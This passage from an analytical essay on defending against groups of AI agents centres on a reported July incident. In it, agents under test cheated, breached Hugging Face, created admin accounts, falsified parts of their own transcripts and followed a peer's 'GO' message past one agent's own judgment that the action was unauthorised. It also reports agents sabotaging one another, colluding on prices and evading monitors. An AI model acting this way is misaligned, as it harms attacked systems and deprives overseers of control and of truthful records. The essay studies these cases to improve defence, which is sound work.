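OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests a different remedy: monitoring agents' reasoning. OpenAI had not used such monitoring on these tests, but it says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim relies on hindsight and concerns better detection by one defender.

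Outside checks on this history are limited. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, and could remove non-public information from the report. The account of who knew what therefore comes mostly from the two companies.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

The guards who waited for three reports did well because they made mistakes independently. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the three-report rule would catch 60% of attacks and give false alarms on 5% of quiet nights, the same as a single guard.

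AI agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* agents' estimates is as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The table shows what this would mean for larger groups:

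| Number of estimates | Independent estimates they are worth if ρ = 0.2 | If ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Forecasts may exaggerate how often models err together, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong, but other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often. Defenders could respond whenever a single agent dissents, but they would then have all the false alarms of the one-report rule.

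Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends that the model monitoring an agent ideally come from a different family. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on estimation questions and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

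These studies tested knowledge and judgement, but a defender needs to know whether two models miss the same attacks, and the results for attacks could be quite different. In Hagag and colleagues' experiments, models differed widely in how often they carried out harmful requests, so mixing models might still protect a group against an attack text that works on only some of them.

The attackers in July also spread a mistaken belief among themselves. Some had read the published paper about the test, which describes a check on how an answer was found, and told others about the check. OpenAI had never installed it, but hundreds of agents then worked for days to get around it.

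Dividing tasks explicitly also matters more when agents are similar. If ten guards each choose one of ten burglars at random, an average of 3.5 burglars are left unpicked, but if the guards are copies that reason alike and all choose the same burglar, nine are left. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes 30 agents that started a software project at the same time, 18 of which gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

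Numbering the agents and assigning each a different task would avoid much of this. The earlier findings on dividing attackers among defenders therefore apply more strongly to copies of one model, and the findings on counting reports apply less strongly.

### Attackers that learn

Most attackers in the older simulations follow fixed rules, whereas the agents in July changed their methods. OpenAI blocked their known route and cleared their message board on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had a new board and another way to reach the internet. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, a second reproduced it and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others switched to it within hours.

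An attacker can change the wording of a message or the speed of a scan in seconds, which weakens results that depend on an attack staying the same after defenders have described it. In Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues' simulation, for example, sharing information with everyone worked so well partly because attackers were limited to ten types of attack. Warnings about a flaw in the defenders' own software should stay useful for longer than descriptions of the attacker's behaviour, because the attacker has to find another flaw once the defenders have repaired the first.

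Attackers who share lessons aren't necessarily much more efficient. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, the connected agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent ones found 21 using 6.5 million.

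The advantage is smaller than it looks, because about half of the 266 flaws were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. When Anthropic counted only the parts that both groups searched, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a defender checking its own software might do well to use both methods.

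Anderson argues that sharing helps more in real attacks, where one agent's discovery can open the way for another and many agents can act before the defenders respond. The events of 11 July fit this argument, but nobody has measured how the same agents would have done without the board.

### Defenders that can be copied

Unlike a ship with a limited stock of interceptors, a company can start another thousand software agents if it can pay for the computing. After the July attack, Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours rather than the usual days. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI in six days to analyse the agents' transcripts and messages. It warns that the AI agents doing much of this work were often unreliable.

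Model refusals, as well as money, can limit a defence. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused to examine the logs because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A defender who plans to call up extra agents in an emergency should check beforehand that they won't refuse the work.

Attackers can copy themselves too, so they could still saturate the defence. If a thousand shots that each succeed 80% of the time face a thousand attackers, about 449 attackers get through when the defenders choose targets at random and 200 when they divide them evenly. These are almost the same proportions as with ten on each side. Having many more defenders than attackers would reduce the losses, but dividing the work still helps when both sides grow together.

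Someone should be more likely to keep watch when each defender loses little by watching. If each of the ten warehouse owners lost 0.3 points for a night of watching instead of 3, the chance that nobody watched would fall from 7.7% to about 0.6%. Extra copies of a defender would still add little if they watched the same thing with the same blind spots.

### Decisions at human speed

Link 16 helped pilots partly by saving them time working out where everyone was. Software agents can read reports much faster than pilots, so they may gain less from this. But human decisions still slowed the defence in July, when attackers moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

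OpenAI now tells staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown. Thirty minutes is short compared with the July attack, which lasted days, but the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes.

The finding that delay can cancel out the value of a warning therefore still holds. Connecting software agents will not help much if their warnings wait for a person to approve the response. Pausing a test is easy to reverse, so it is a good candidate for an automatic response.

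### Identities and records that agents can fake

The guarantee in the theorem on compromised members holds with three liars among ten guards but not with four among eleven, so an attacker who controls three of the ten can break it by adding one false identity. An AI agent can start using another name with almost no effort, which makes this attack much easier than it would be among human guards.

The agents on the July message board chose their own names, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The theorem can still apply to AI agents if someone outside the group controls who may join and the agents can't obtain the keys that prove membership. An attacker with a defender's key could sign messages as that defender.

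Defenders may not be able to trust an agent's record of its own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record. The falsifications it found were only small tests, but it may have missed more sophisticated ones. A group that relies on its members' logs to identify liars should keep those logs where the members can't alter them.

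Some agents are better than others at noticing a dishonest source. In an Anthropic test, agents made 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agents that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the agents could check them against each other. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

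Too much suspicion can also hurt defenders, because the one they doubt may be the only one to have seen an attack. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong choice, and each agent also had facts that the others needed. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

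Rajivan's human teams had the same difficulty with facts that only one member knew. The result also supports Manso's finding that software agents can do well by sending everything to one coordinator, provided the coordinator has time to read it all and is not under the attacker's control.

### Messages that give orders

Unlike a firewall, which can only act on a worm warning or ignore it, a language-model agent might start attacking other systems. In July, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

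Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so this doesn't mean that 90% of agents would obey any message. Some agents read about the attack and refused to join, and others tried to stop particular actions.

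The benefit of a well-connected network can reverse when agents accept each other's goals. In the worm simulations, more connections between defenders usually let protection spread faster. Among agents that accept each other's goals, more connections can also let one compromised agent recruit others. Short warnings in a fixed format preserve more of the benefit seen in the simulations. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

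### When groups grow

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents in each group shared a forum and a code repository. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the game, and the drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet agents proposed 876 changes and Opus agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

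Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on files with other agents. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Adding agents to a group with a common channel therefore doesn't necessarily improve coordination. But Anthropic varied the size of the groups, not how well connected their members were, and a larger group working on one game has more opportunities for conflict however well its members can communicate. To isolate the effect of connection, researchers could keep 80 agents in every group and remove the forum from half of them.

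The agents that kept to their own files had in effect divided the project into zones. But when attackers concentrate on one zone, defenders have to work together there, a skill that most of Anthropic's models lacked.

Agents can also mistake each other for enemies. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program and didn't tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Agents using Mythos 5 eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Something similar could happen if one defending agent were told to keep a server running and another to disconnect any machine that looked suspicious.

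Anderson draws four lessons from the July attack and two other incidents:

- a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent seems safe alone
- agents in similar situations may all start misbehaving together
- groups that escape control will tend to adopt more ambitious goals than single agents
- training agents to avoid conflict may make them collude, while training them to resist each other may make them fight

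The first two have the most support. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, for instance, agents using one model carried out more harmful requests when they worked as a team. Anthropic's experiments also give some support to the fourth, since agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other, and agents selling the same product quickly agreed to keep prices high.

The third is much more speculative. Anderson reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help and will therefore recruit more widely, but acknowledges that the July incident gives mixed evidence. Those agents spent days trying to cheat on a test and never moved on to anything larger.

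### Sharing incidents between AI developers

A few short pieces of information, such as matching credentials and the name of an account the agents had used, finally connected the two investigations in July. Companies could compare details like these automatically without handing over their full logs. That would also avoid spreading stolen credentials, which Hugging Face wanted to keep inside its own systems.

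Some arrangements for sharing information about threats already exist. OpenAI reported a flaw in the software service to the service's developer on 6 July, one day after discovering the compromise. Such reporting is standard practice in computer security and can protect everyone who uses the product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Its members included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Hugging Face, so it would need a wider membership to cover attacks like the one in July. The agreement is also private, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it has prevented any attacks.

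METR has proposed independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. These investigations could help developers prevent the next incident, but they are too slow to warn anyone during an attack.

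A developer that reports an incident also exposes its own failures and perhaps its commercial secrets. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions it gave the agents, which other developers would want when checking their own tests for the same problem. METR says the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced how it drafted its report.

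Published details can also help attackers, including AI agents. The agents had already used the test's public paper and code to plan their cheating. Anderson says accounts of the July attack will almost certainly appear in future models' training data, and worries that repeated incidents could reinforce the behaviour. This is a reason to send technical details only to defenders who can use them, and to publish a less detailed account for everyone else.

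If developers all adopted the same monitor after each incident, they would also share its weaknesses, and an attacker who got past one developer's monitor could get past them all. Sharing the evidence but letting each developer build and test its own detector would reduce this risk. However, it would take longer, and in July hundreds of agents were using a new method within hours of its discovery.
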